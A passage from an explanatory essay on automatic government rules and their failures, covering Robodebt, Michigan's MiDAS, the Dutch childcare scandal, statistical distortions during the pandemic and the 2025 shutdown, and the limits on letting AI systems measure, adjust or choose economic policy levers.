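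A needless 15-minute halt also does little damage. A central bank can easily change a wrong interest rate at its next meeting, but the effects on borrowing and jobs last much longer. An authority can release a capital buffer overnight but has to give banks time to rebuild it, so a mistaken release is harmful if heavy losses arrive before they have done so.

Anticipation of a rule can help or hurt, depending on how abruptly the rule takes effect. If investors expect the Fed to respond to inflation, long-term interest rates start rising before it acts, which helps to curb inflation. Investors have no reason to rush to act before the Taylor rule does, because a slightly larger output gap changes the rate only slightly. A market closure is sudden. One more small fall stops everyone from selling, so investors have a reason to sell early, which can push the market toward the threshold. Dividend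 limits on banks also take effect at a threshold, but the danger of crossing it makes banks stay away from it. Rule makers can make the consequence more gradual, as Sweden did when it spread out its pension cuts. Where that is impossible, as with a market closure, they can set the final threshold so far from the first that few people expect to reach it.

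## Rules that decide individual cases

Governments also use fixed rules to decide whether a person gets a benefit, owes a debt or pays more tax. A faulty rule of this kind can affect hundreds of thousands of people separately, and each may assume the mistake is their own. A badly designed trading halt, by contrast, affects every investor at once, so everyone notices it within days.

### Robodebt

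From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme divided each total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

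Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no earnings and gets a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The scheme averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a rule invented for this example), earnings of A$1,000 would have cut it by A$450. Although she owes nothing, the scheme calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 thirteen times, or A$5,850, and adds a 10 percent penalty, which raises the bill to A$6,435.

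Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case in 2019 led the government to admit that the method was unlawful. She had worked full-time for half the tax year and then studied on a student benefit. Uneven incomes like hers were normal. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, reported in Austaxpolicy that at most 10 percent of benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, and less than 3 percent of those on youth payments did.

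Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for a person to check, if necessary with the employer. Robodebt was designed to review 866,857 cases with as little staff time as possible, according to the extracts from the official inquiry in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Recipients had to disprove the averaged figure, which stood if they didn't reply. In the pilots, only about 40 percent got in touch. Many cases were about five years old, so people had moved, and the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for just six months. Some recipients logged in and confirmed their annual earnings without being warned that the system would average them. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online version had debts based on averaging.

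The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government took some of the money directly from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with benefits law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. People could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department then corrected those people's debts and kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials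 had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared four other people.

The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds and canceled debts. Documents that the inquiry later made public supported a new claim for compensation, which alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs, and the court approved this in June 2026. People from whom the government collected false debts can take A$1,750 without giving evidence, or ask for an individual assessment. Close relatives can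 also claim if a false debt contributed to a death and they became mentally ill as a result. Services Australia expects the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about A$1 billion of canceled debts that the government never collected. Without those debts, the cost is about A$1.4 billion, and over half of that is refunds. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

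The same agency had made a related mistake for decades while working from individual payslips, so automation wasn't the only problem. When pay periods and benefit fortnights didn't match, it spread earnings over days on which people hadn't worked. This affected A$4.31 billion of debts and almost three million people between the early 1990s and 2020, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). In a sample of the debts, the agency had charged 64 percent of people too much and 29 percent too little. Robodebt did its damage far faster, sending out 20,000 letters a week at its height.

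### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let a computer decide that people had committed fraud. Its system, MiDAS, did this from October 2013 to August 2015. Federal court rulings describe the steps:

1. MiDAS took the wages an employer had reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. If the claimant had reported no income in some of those weeks, it flagged the claim.
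2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. It made a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't reply or chose certain answers.
4. It sent a notice and started collecting the money, for instance from wages and tax refunds.

The first step uses the same averaging as Robodebt, but over quarters instead of years. The third step is worse, because fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional misstatement, and an unanswered letter is not evidence of intent. The stakes were also higher, because the state could add a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. A supposed overpayment of $2,000 could therefore become a debt of $10,000. None of this required advanced technology. MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence," according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et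 al* (2020).

The state acknowledged that 93 percent of the findings were wrong when no human had reviewed them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. That figure came from an early review. A fuller one in 2017 covered 62,784 cases against 49,910 people, as Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reported. It reversed about 85 percent of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of those in which an employee had taken some part. (Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake, since a reversal means only that the state couldn't show fraud.)

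The agency refunded $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that a judge approved a separate $20 million class-action settlement for about 3,200 people in early 2024. Many others never had a real chance to object, because a finding became final if the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, even if the notice had gone to an old address. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. In 2017 it said it would continue to delay collection while an appeal was pending, which protects only claimants who know there is a finding to appeal.

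### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In Australia and Michigan, the main fault was in how the systems decided who owed money. The Dutch childcare scandal shows that the formula for how much people owe can do as much harm. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, of which the allowance covered €10,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, the authority would have reclaimed a few hundred euros under a proportional rule. Instead, it reclaimed the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

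The authority also used a statistical model, trained on earlier cases, to score applications for risk. For several years the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials checked the applications with high scores but weren't shown why the scores were high. The checks therefore fell more heavily on some groups, and all-or-nothing recovery made even the small errors officials found ruinous. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

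### Payments from records the government already has

In spring 2020 the US government used tax records to pay people, and this went much better. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began sending the first stimulus payments about two weeks after Congress approved them, while state unemployment offices were still struggling with backlogs. The IRS took incomes, family sizes and bank details from 2018 and 2019 tax returns, so most people didn't have to apply. By early June it had sent 159 million payments worth about $267 billion.

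The old records were often wrong about people's current incomes, just as averaged earnings were in Australia. But Congress had designed the payment as an advance on a tax credit for 2020. Anyone whose income had fallen could claim the rest on their next tax return, and anyone whose income had risen could keep the money, so the government bore the cost of overpayments. GAO found that nearly $1.4 billion had gone to dead people by the end of April, but this was only about half a percent of the amount sent by June.

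The more serious failure was that the records didn't include people who earned too little to have to file a tax return. They didn't get the payment automatically, though some of them probably needed it most. That September the IRS wrote to about nine million people who might have missed a payment.

Governments can also use existing data to enroll people in a program or keep them enrolled. American schools check their pupil lists against food aid records and give free meals to the children who appear in both, without an application. Medicaid has to renew people's health coverage without a form if data the state already holds show that they still qualify. In 2023 it emerged that about 30 states had programmed this check for whole households instead of individuals. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so many children who were still eligible lost coverage when their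 family didn't return a form. About half a million people got their coverage back.

### Who bears the error

The Medicaid mistake shows that an automatic decision can be unsafe even when its purpose is benign. Its safety depends more on what happens to a person when the data are wrong and nobody replies. It is reasonable to ask about a mismatch between tax and benefit records, but Robodebt treated silence as agreement and turned the mismatch into a debt. Under the older procedure, an official asked the employer when nobody replied.

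An agency has little reason to choose the safer default if the harm from its errors falls on other people. Suppose checking a case takes $100 of staff time and a false demand does $1,000 of harm to the recipient. Checking is worthwhile if more than one demand in ten is false. At Michigan's initial error rate, skipping the check saves $100 and does $930 of harm on average. But only the saving appears in the agency's budget, which improves further if people pay debts they don't owe. A mistaken stimulus payment, by contrast, appears as a loss in the government's own accounts, where auditors look for it.

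Paying by default has its own risks. Bridge Michigan noted that after the MiDAS scandal, Michigan's agency paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters during the pandemic. Many exploited new programs that initially required little proof. The stimulus checks were safer because the IRS already had records on most recipients, often including their bank details. A government without such records needs to verify identity before it pays, even if this delays help.

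The timing of an appeal matters most to people without savings, because a refund three years later doesn't undo an eviction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely an error was and how much an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and what the hearing would cost the government. Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, and the medical evidence was fairly reliable. By that test, Michigan should have given people a hearing first, since the losses were large and almost all the computer's findings were wrong.

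### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments because it lets a parliament authorize automated decisions about benefits or taxes.

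An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could cover a government risk score that officials nearly always follow. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score like the Dutch one, which selected families for checks but didn't itself end their allowance.

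Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, although strict limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't require any of this before the decision takes effect, so a person may have to contest a debt while paying it.

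Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making draws distinctions closer to the ones that mattered in these cases. Before a federal department uses an automated system, it must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, based on how serious its effects are and how easily they can be reversed. A computer can decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The directive also covers systems that only assist officials. However, it is an internal government policy, so it is easier to change than a statute, and departments assess their own systems.

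In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules their systems apply, and that a public body have the power to audit them. It also recommended that the benefits agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computers make. Carney finds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes.

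A specific law on automation might not have stopped Robodebt, which already broke ordinary benefits law. Publishing important first-level tribunal rulings on benefits, one of the commission's less prominent recommendations, would address this more directly. When one person proved a rule unlawful, others who got the same letter could find out.

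## How an unprecedented shock breaks a rule

Robodebt would have produced false debts in any year, because averaging never suited irregular incomes. But a rule that has worked for decades can also fail when conditions change. The remedy depends on whether the fault lies in the statistic, its link to the government's goal, the supply of data, or the model behind the formula.

### A statistic that stops measuring correctly

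The official US unemployment rate for April 2020 was 14.7 percent, but the true rate may have been as high as 19.5 percent. Each month, interviewers ask people who have a job but did no work in the survey week why they were absent. Someone on vacation counts as employed, but someone whose restaurant had closed because of the virus should have counted as unemployed on temporary layoff. Many interviewers instead recorded "other reasons," so the person was counted as employed.

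The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions* (2020) compares the 8.1 million people in the "other reasons" group in April 2020 with about 620,000 in a normal April, an excess of about 7.5 million. Counting the excess as unemployed raises total unemployment from 22.5 million to 30.0 million, in a labor force of 155.8 million. The unemployment rate before seasonal adjustment rises from 14.4 to 19.2 percent, and adding the same 4.8 points to the headline rate gives 19.5 percent. This is an upper limit, because some of these people may not have expected to be called back, and absent business owners were correctly counted as employed.

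The bureau published the estimate but didn't change the official rate. Its *Update on the Misclassification that Affected the Unemployment Rate* explains that interviewers hadn't asked the follow-up questions needed to reclassify anyone, and that changing answers afterwards could have looked like manipulation. Despite clearer instructions before the April survey and conference calls before the May survey, as many as 4.9 million people were still misclassified in May.

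How much such an error matters depends on the formula. Both 14.7 and 19.5 percent are far above every threshold in Extended Benefits. But the rule that Dynan and Elmendorf simulated pays in proportion to unemployment, so the extra 4.8 points would have raised its June payment from about $200 billion to about $285 billion. For Sahm's trigger, the smaller error in March mattered more. The bureau estimated at the time that March's official rate of 4.4 percent could be too low by almost a point. Sahm's measure was about 0.3 that month. A rate of 5.0 percent would have raised it to 0.5 and started payments five weeks earlier.

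Weekly claims for unemployment benefits had a different fault, which came from seasonal adjustment. Statisticians normally remove seasonal patterns by dividing the count by a factor. If claims in a certain week usually run 10 percent below the year's average, the factor is 0.9, and a count of 200,000 becomes about 222,000. At 6 million claims, the same factor adds about 667,000, although the season caused almost none of those layoffs. Over eight weeks in spring 2020, the adjusted total was 3 million above the actual count, according to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In one July week, adjusted claims rose while the actual number fell from 1.5 million to 1.4 million (Axios, 2020).

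*Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS* (Monsell 2021) shows that the method also understated the peak in late March. In August 2020 the government switched to adding or subtracting a fixed number of claims for each week of the year. The problem did not affect Extended Benefits, because its insured unemployment rate uses unadjusted claims.

### An accurate number that misleads

Average hourly earnings in the United States rose by $1.34 in April 2020, almost 5 percent in a month, even though hardly anyone had received a raise. The average was correct, but it rose because low-paid workers had lost their jobs and were no longer counted, which made it useless as a guide to pay.

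A British pension rule ran into a similar problem a year later. Under the "triple lock," the state pension rises each April by the highest of average earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent. The earnings link is meant to let pensioners share in workers' rising living standards. In 2020, under the furlough scheme, the government paid most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and many of these workers received 80 percent of their usual pay. Someone who normally earned £500 a week dropped to £400, and their return to £500 a year later counted as a 25 percent raise in the earnings statistics.

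Earnings growth rose from 4.3 percent in January to March 2021 to 8.8 percent in April to June, according to LCP's *New earnings data piles pressure on Chancellor over triple lock pension pledge* (2021). It was 8.3 percent for May to July, the period the pension formula uses. On September 7, the minister for pensions, Thérèse Coffey, suspended the earnings link for one year. Pensions rose by 3.1 percent, in line with inflation. The suspension saved around £4 billion, according to Financial Reporter's *Pensions triple lock scrapped for 2022/23*.

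A year earlier, Parliament had made the opposite change, amending the law to allow a 2.5 percent increase in pensions. Earnings had fallen, and the law would otherwise have frozen them, as a minister recalled in Hansard's *Social Security (Up-rating of Benefits) Bill* (2021).

Choosing the highest number every year makes the distortion worse. Earnings fell by about 1 percent in the first year and rose by 8.3 percent in the second, so they grew by 7.2 percent over the two years. Under the lock, pensions don't fall with earnings but rise with the whole rebound, so they would have gone up by 2.5 percent and then 8.3 percent, a total of 11 percent. If the formula had compared earnings with their level two years earlier and subtracted the 2.5 percent already paid, the second increase would have been 4.6 percent. By that standard, the government's improvised 3.1 percent was too low. It was also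 badly timed, because inflation had reached 9 percent by the month pensioners received it.

The credit-to-GDP gap misleads in much the same way when GDP collapses. Both formulas compare two numbers, and the shock moved the one the designers had assumed would be steady.

### A month with no data

The US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and nobody carried out the October household survey, so the United States will never have an unemployment rate for that month. Employers can look up an old payroll, but people can't reliably say weeks later whether they were looking for work in a particular week. Only 64.0 percent of households responded to the November survey, the lowest share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*.

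Sahm's trigger compares the three-month average unemployment rate with the lowest such average of the previous year, which was about 4.07 percent. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in September and 4.6 percent in November, but the October figure is missing, so the November result depends on the value assumed for October.

| October rate | Three-month average | Sahm's measure for November |
|---|---|---|
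| 4.4%, repeating September | 4.47% | 0.40 |
| 4.5%, the midpoint | 4.50% | 0.43 |
| 4.7%, a possible true value | 4.57% | 0.50, so support starts |

Econbrowser's *A Conjectured Sahm Index for November [corrected]* used the midpoint for the missing October rate and got 0.43, the same as the official series. The measure then fell to 0.35 in December, so the missing rate probably did no harm. But an October rate of 4.7 percent was quite possible, since sampling error alone can move the rate by about 0.2 points between months.

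A law can settle such questions beforehand, as the rules for inflation-protected Treasury bonds do. The value of these bonds rises with consumer prices, and the price survey had also stopped. If the index for a month is missing, the Treasury calculates a substitute:

new index = last index × (last index ÷ index 12 months before it)^(1/12).

Prices had risen 3.0 percent over the year to September, so the substitute for October was about 0.25 percent higher than September's index. The Treasury had never needed this clause since it launched the bonds in 1997, according to Kitco's *US government shutdown may prompt first-ever workaround for inflation-protected bonds* (2025). It applied the formula to a $2.1 trillion market without much argument. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* adds that the substitute is final, even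 if real data appear later.

The price index itself had a worse fallback. Its standard procedure is to repeat the last price collected when a whole month's prices are missing, so for October the Bureau of Labor Statistics copied rents from April. It knew this would understate inflation, but it didn't want to introduce untested judgment at the last minute, which people might have taken for manipulation. A later study by the bureau found that the published figures put annual rent inflation 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points lower than several other ways of filling the gap would have. The difference disappeared in April 2026, when interviewers returned to the same homes.

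If the unemployment rate that triggers support is missing, it would probably be best to continue any support already running, because families can't wait for the next survey. To decide whether to start support, a law could name a second statistic. Extended Benefits already has one, based on weekly unemployment claims. The states' October unemployment rates are also missing, but states kept counting claims through the shutdown, so the Department of Labor could still report that no state qualified in the week ending November 1.

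### Pressure on the people who count

Two months before the shutdown, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report and accused her without evidence of rigging the numbers. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, found that measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply afterwards, and used this to estimate that public trust in the statistics is worth about $25 for every dollar of the agency's budget. The estimate is rough, partly because the administration announced new tariffs in the same week, which may also have raised uncertainty.

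In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, as McEntarfer's successor. His confirmation may ease concerns about trust, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). Statistics can also get worse without interference. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that lost expertise will take time to replace.

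Automatic payments give a government a financial interest in its own statistics. Argentina had issued securities that paid investors extra when its economy grew fast enough. In 2014 it updated the base year of its GDP figures, which put 2013 growth at 2.92 percent, below the 3.22 percent needed to trigger a payment. It then stopped publishing the old series. The IMF had asked for the update, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case*, so the change doesn't prove manipulation. England's High Court nevertheless sided with the investors in *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023), while a US judge ruled for Argentina over similar securities, according to Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. A trigger law should therefore specify which version of a statistic counts after the method changes, and who decides.

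### When the model no longer fits

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the policy. Suppose past tax credits for new equipment came as surprises, and each one raised investment. The government now writes a rule that starts a 10 percent credit once unemployment has risen by 0.5 percentage points. Unemployment is up by 0.3 points, and a firm that wants a $100,000 machine thinks the credit has a 60 percent chance of starting soon. Waiting gains the firm $6,000 on average and costs, say, $2,000 in lost profit, so it waits. If many firms do the same, investment falls, unemployment rises further and the credit starts. Data on the earlier credits would not show this effect, because firms did not know those credits were coming.

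It is less certain how often the Lucas critique matters in practice. Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed found in 2005 that past changes in American monetary policy had been too small to change the estimated relationships much. The critique is more likely to matter for a rule with a sharp threshold and a large reward for waiting.

A large enough shock can also take a formula beyond the range of past data, even if nobody anticipates the rule. Suppose the aid a small country needs, in billions of dollars, is x + 0.2x², where x is the rise in unemployment in percentage points. Officials don't know this. They have only their estimates of the need in three small slumps, and the estimate for the middle one is slightly too high, at 2.1 instead of 1.95. One adviser fits a straight line to these estimates, and another fits a curve that passes through all three.

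| Rise in unemployment | Aid needed | Officials' estimate | Straight line | Exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 points | 1.95 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 points | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 points | 30 | None | 15.6 | −13.2 |

In a slump five times larger than the worst on record, the straight line provides about half of what the country needs. The exact curve takes $13.2 billion out of the economy. The curve has the right general shape, but with so few observations, a small error in one bends it the wrong way. Nothing in the first three rows points to either result.

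Linear rules can also overestimate the effect of a shock. US unemployment averaged 13 percent in the second quarter of 2020, about 9.4 points higher than at the end of 2019. By Okun's law, output should have fallen by about 19 percent, but it fell by only about 10 percent. Unlike in most earlier recessions, many people on layoff were waiting to return to the same job.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for calculating them. A stock exchange can use data from thousands of trading days to estimate how often prices fall by 7 percent. Before 2020, nobody had data on a modern economy in which governments closed businesses nationwide.

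Even if people can always put a probability on an event by saying what bet they would accept, this doesn't help much when well-informed people would accept very different bets. Suppose a standby payment system costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion in a disaster, so it is worth building if the chance of a disaster is above 5 percent. If experts' estimates range from 6 to 30 percent, they can agree to build it without agreeing on the odds. If the estimates range from 1 to 30 percent, averaging them hides the real choice of how much to pay for protection against the worst case.

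### When to do less

William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) considers how strongly to act when the effect of acting is uncertain. Let g be the gap in output that the government wants to close, P the size of the policy, and b the effect of each unit, with average b̄ and variance σ². If g is known, the expected squared error is

(g − b̄P)² + σ²P²,

which is smallest when P = b̄g ÷ (b̄² + σ²). With a gap of 4 and a certain effect of 1, the best policy is 4. If the variance is 0.25, it falls to 3.2. A larger policy closes more of the gap but makes the result more erratic, so it is better to stop a little short. Uncertainty about the gap alone does not have this effect. The government should then simply aim at its average estimate.

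Several conditions reverse this advice. Brainard himself showed that the best response depends on whether the policy tends to work better in bigger slumps. In the example, P rises above 4 if the covariance between the gap and the effect exceeds 1. The formula also treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad, which is wrong for a bank run. If stopping the run takes $38 billion, a government that cautiously lends $32 billion may lose the bank and much of the money. Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank unsure how long inflation will persist may need to respond more strongly, because inflation could become entrenched while it waits.

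Economists have also looked for rules that work tolerably well whichever model is right. In 1999, Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams tested interest-rate rules in four models of the American economy. Simple rules, based on inflation, the output gap and the previous interest rate, did almost as well as complicated rules in the models the complicated ones were designed for. When the economists tried the rules in a different model, the complicated rules' performance fell more. But the four models had a good deal in common, and Levin and Williams later found that rules designed for models in which people look ahead could perform terribly in one where people mostly extrapolate from the past.

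Simplicity therefore helps most when data are scarce and competing models disagree about details. It doesn't help if the simple rule depends on something that has changed, as the triple lock did. A better precaution is to leave out numbers that nobody can observe. Athanasios Orphanides and Williams proposed in 2002 that central banks adjust interest rates when unemployment changes, so they needn't know its normal level. When unemployment stops rising, such a rule leaves the interest rate low. The look-back in Extended Benefits also avoids estimating a normal level, but it withdraws support at that point.

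### Forecasters in 2021

Officials who decide case by case also rely on experience, and it misled them badly after the pandemic. The table shows Federal Reserve policymakers' median inflation forecasts for each year.

| Date of forecast | Inflation in 2021 | Inflation in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| June 2021 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| December 2021 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Outcome | Nearly 6% | Nearly 6% |

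The policymakers kept raising the forecast for the current year while expecting inflation to return almost to normal in the next. The European Central Bank did no better. In December 2021 it forecast 3.2 percent inflation for 2022, and the result was 8.4 percent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains part of these errors, but American inflation was already far above the forecasts before the invasion. For about three decades inflation had seldom strayed far from 2 percent for long, so forecasters were also extrapolating, with little recent evidence of how inflation behaves when demand is very strong and supply shocks persist.

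Taylor's formula doesn't need a forecast. With inflation at 4 percent, about its level in mid-2021, and output at its potential, it gives an interest rate of 7 percent. That may well have been too high, but rates did need to rise. Similar formulas had been far off in 2020, so neither method was reliable throughout the pandemic.

Officials can change course without a new law, as the Fed eventually did, while the 1981 fault in the insured unemployment rate was still ending benefits too soon in 2020. But a fixed formula can make an error easier to see. It was obvious that British workers had not become 8.3 percent better off, and the government dropped the earnings link before it affected any pensions. The belief that inflation would soon pass lasted for most of 2021 because each bad month had a plausible explanation.

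## AI systems that move policy levers

The British pension formula did not distinguish real pay rises from increases caused by workers coming off furlough. An AI system that also used the furlough statistics might have detected the difference, as officials did. How useful or dangerous such a system would be depends on how much it could do in response.

### Measuring, adjusting and choosing

An AI system can measure conditions for a fixed rule, adjust the rule's result within legal limits, or choose the action itself. The payment rule that Dynan and Elmendorf simulated shows how the possible damage grows from one role to the next. It pays households $25 billion a month when unemployment is one percentage point above its base rate and GDP is $30 trillion.

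| Role of the AI system | What the law fixes | What the AI system supplies | How far an AI error can move the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The formula | An estimate of unemployment | $2.5 billion for each 0.1 point of error |
| Adjusting within a band | The formula and a band of 20 percent on either side | An amount between $20 billion and $30 billion | $5 billion a month |
| Choosing | A goal, such as low unemployment with stable prices | Which lever to move, and how far | As much as the system has authority to spend |

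When a rule has a threshold, a measurement close to it can determine the outcome. After the 2025 shutdown, whether Sahm's trigger was met in November depended on the value assumed for October's missing unemployment rate. An AI system that estimated that number would have determined whether support started nationwide. A formula whose output changes gradually is safer in this respect.

The band limits how far the AI can depart from the formula in any month, but errors in the same direction can add up to $60 billion over a year, so a law could also cap the total departure for the year. The band also limits how far the AI can correct errors in the formula itself. In June 2020, counting the misclassified workers as unemployed would have raised the payment from about $200 billion to about $285 billion. An AI that had spotted the error could have raised the payment only to $240 billion, less than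 half of the increase needed.

The AI also has to be right fairly often to be worth having. Suppose the formula is always $5 billion too high or too low, and the AI moves the payment by $5 billion in the direction it judges correct. The error disappears if the AI is right and doubles to $10 billion if it is wrong. The average error therefore falls as long as the AI is right more than half the time. But if a $10 billion error does four times as much harm as a $5 billion one, as in Brainard's calculation, the AI has to be right more than three quarters of the time. By that measure, a system that is right 60 percent of the time should move the payment by only $1 billion.

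### What governments let AI do today

No government is known to let a trained AI model set an interest rate, a tax rate or the size of a national payment. The most ambitious official plan is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. The purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making," according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

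The government has launched more modest systems so far. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the first four agents. One supports procurement staff, one helps verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer service workers, and one assists IT teams. None sets a tax or a payment. In August the project expanded to strategy and policy work, and an official summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables," according to ANI's *UAE Agentic AI* (2026). In November the Cabinet presented a federal AI platform, FedAI, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). That month it also approved Mira, an AI concierge for government services, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

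The plan's incentives are a concern because they give ministers little reason to report that a system isn't ready. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new systems. Under the framework described in Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry's own team sets targets and the indicators for judging the results.

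Presight, an Abu Dhabi company, says it already processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government (The National, 2026). It isn't clear what counts as a decision, and many may be routine steps in handling documents. But checking each one for a minute would take more than 4,000 full-time staff. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this is a general problem, because the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result. The problem hardly applies to the big economic levers. A national payment changes once a month and an interest rate perhaps eight times a year, so a person has plenty of time to review what an AI system proposes.

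Some governments do let software change a permission or a price for individuals. Since 2018 Canada's immigration department has used a model based on officers' past decisions to sort applications for visitor visas. The model can find a routine application eligible without an officer's help, but it can't refuse one, and an officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record. Medicare began a trial in six American states in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments. A clinician has to make any decision not to pay. Both arrangements avoid the worst feature of Robodebt, since the software can't take anything away by itself. (The companies in the Medicare trial do earn a share of what the program saves, which gives them a reason to look for refusals.)

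Road tolls come closer to the band in the table. When Minnesota opened express lanes on Interstate 394 in 2005, software could adjust the toll between 25 cents and $8 every three minutes as traffic built up. The software followed a written formula, not a trained model. Tolls suit automation unusually well because sensors count the cars directly and a wrong price lasts only a few minutes.

Central banks have mostly limited AI to measurement and drafting. Giuseppe Bruno of the Bank of Italy built a system that downloads inflation figures for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, checks them for gaps and outliers, looks for trends, and writes a short report with charts. It records the source of every figure. He also built a financial stability index for Italian banks, which weights bad loans and capital at 30 percent each, and cash reserves and market risk at 20 percent each. A value below −2 signals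 a crisis.

Both systems are meant to support economists. But if a law tied banks' capital requirements to such an index, choosing the weights would become a policy decision. If the four scores were −1, −1, −3.5 and −3, for example, the index would be −1.9 with Bruno's weights, just short of a crisis. With equal weights it would be about −2.1, and a rule that released capital when the index fell below −2 would take effect.

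### Experiments in simulated economies

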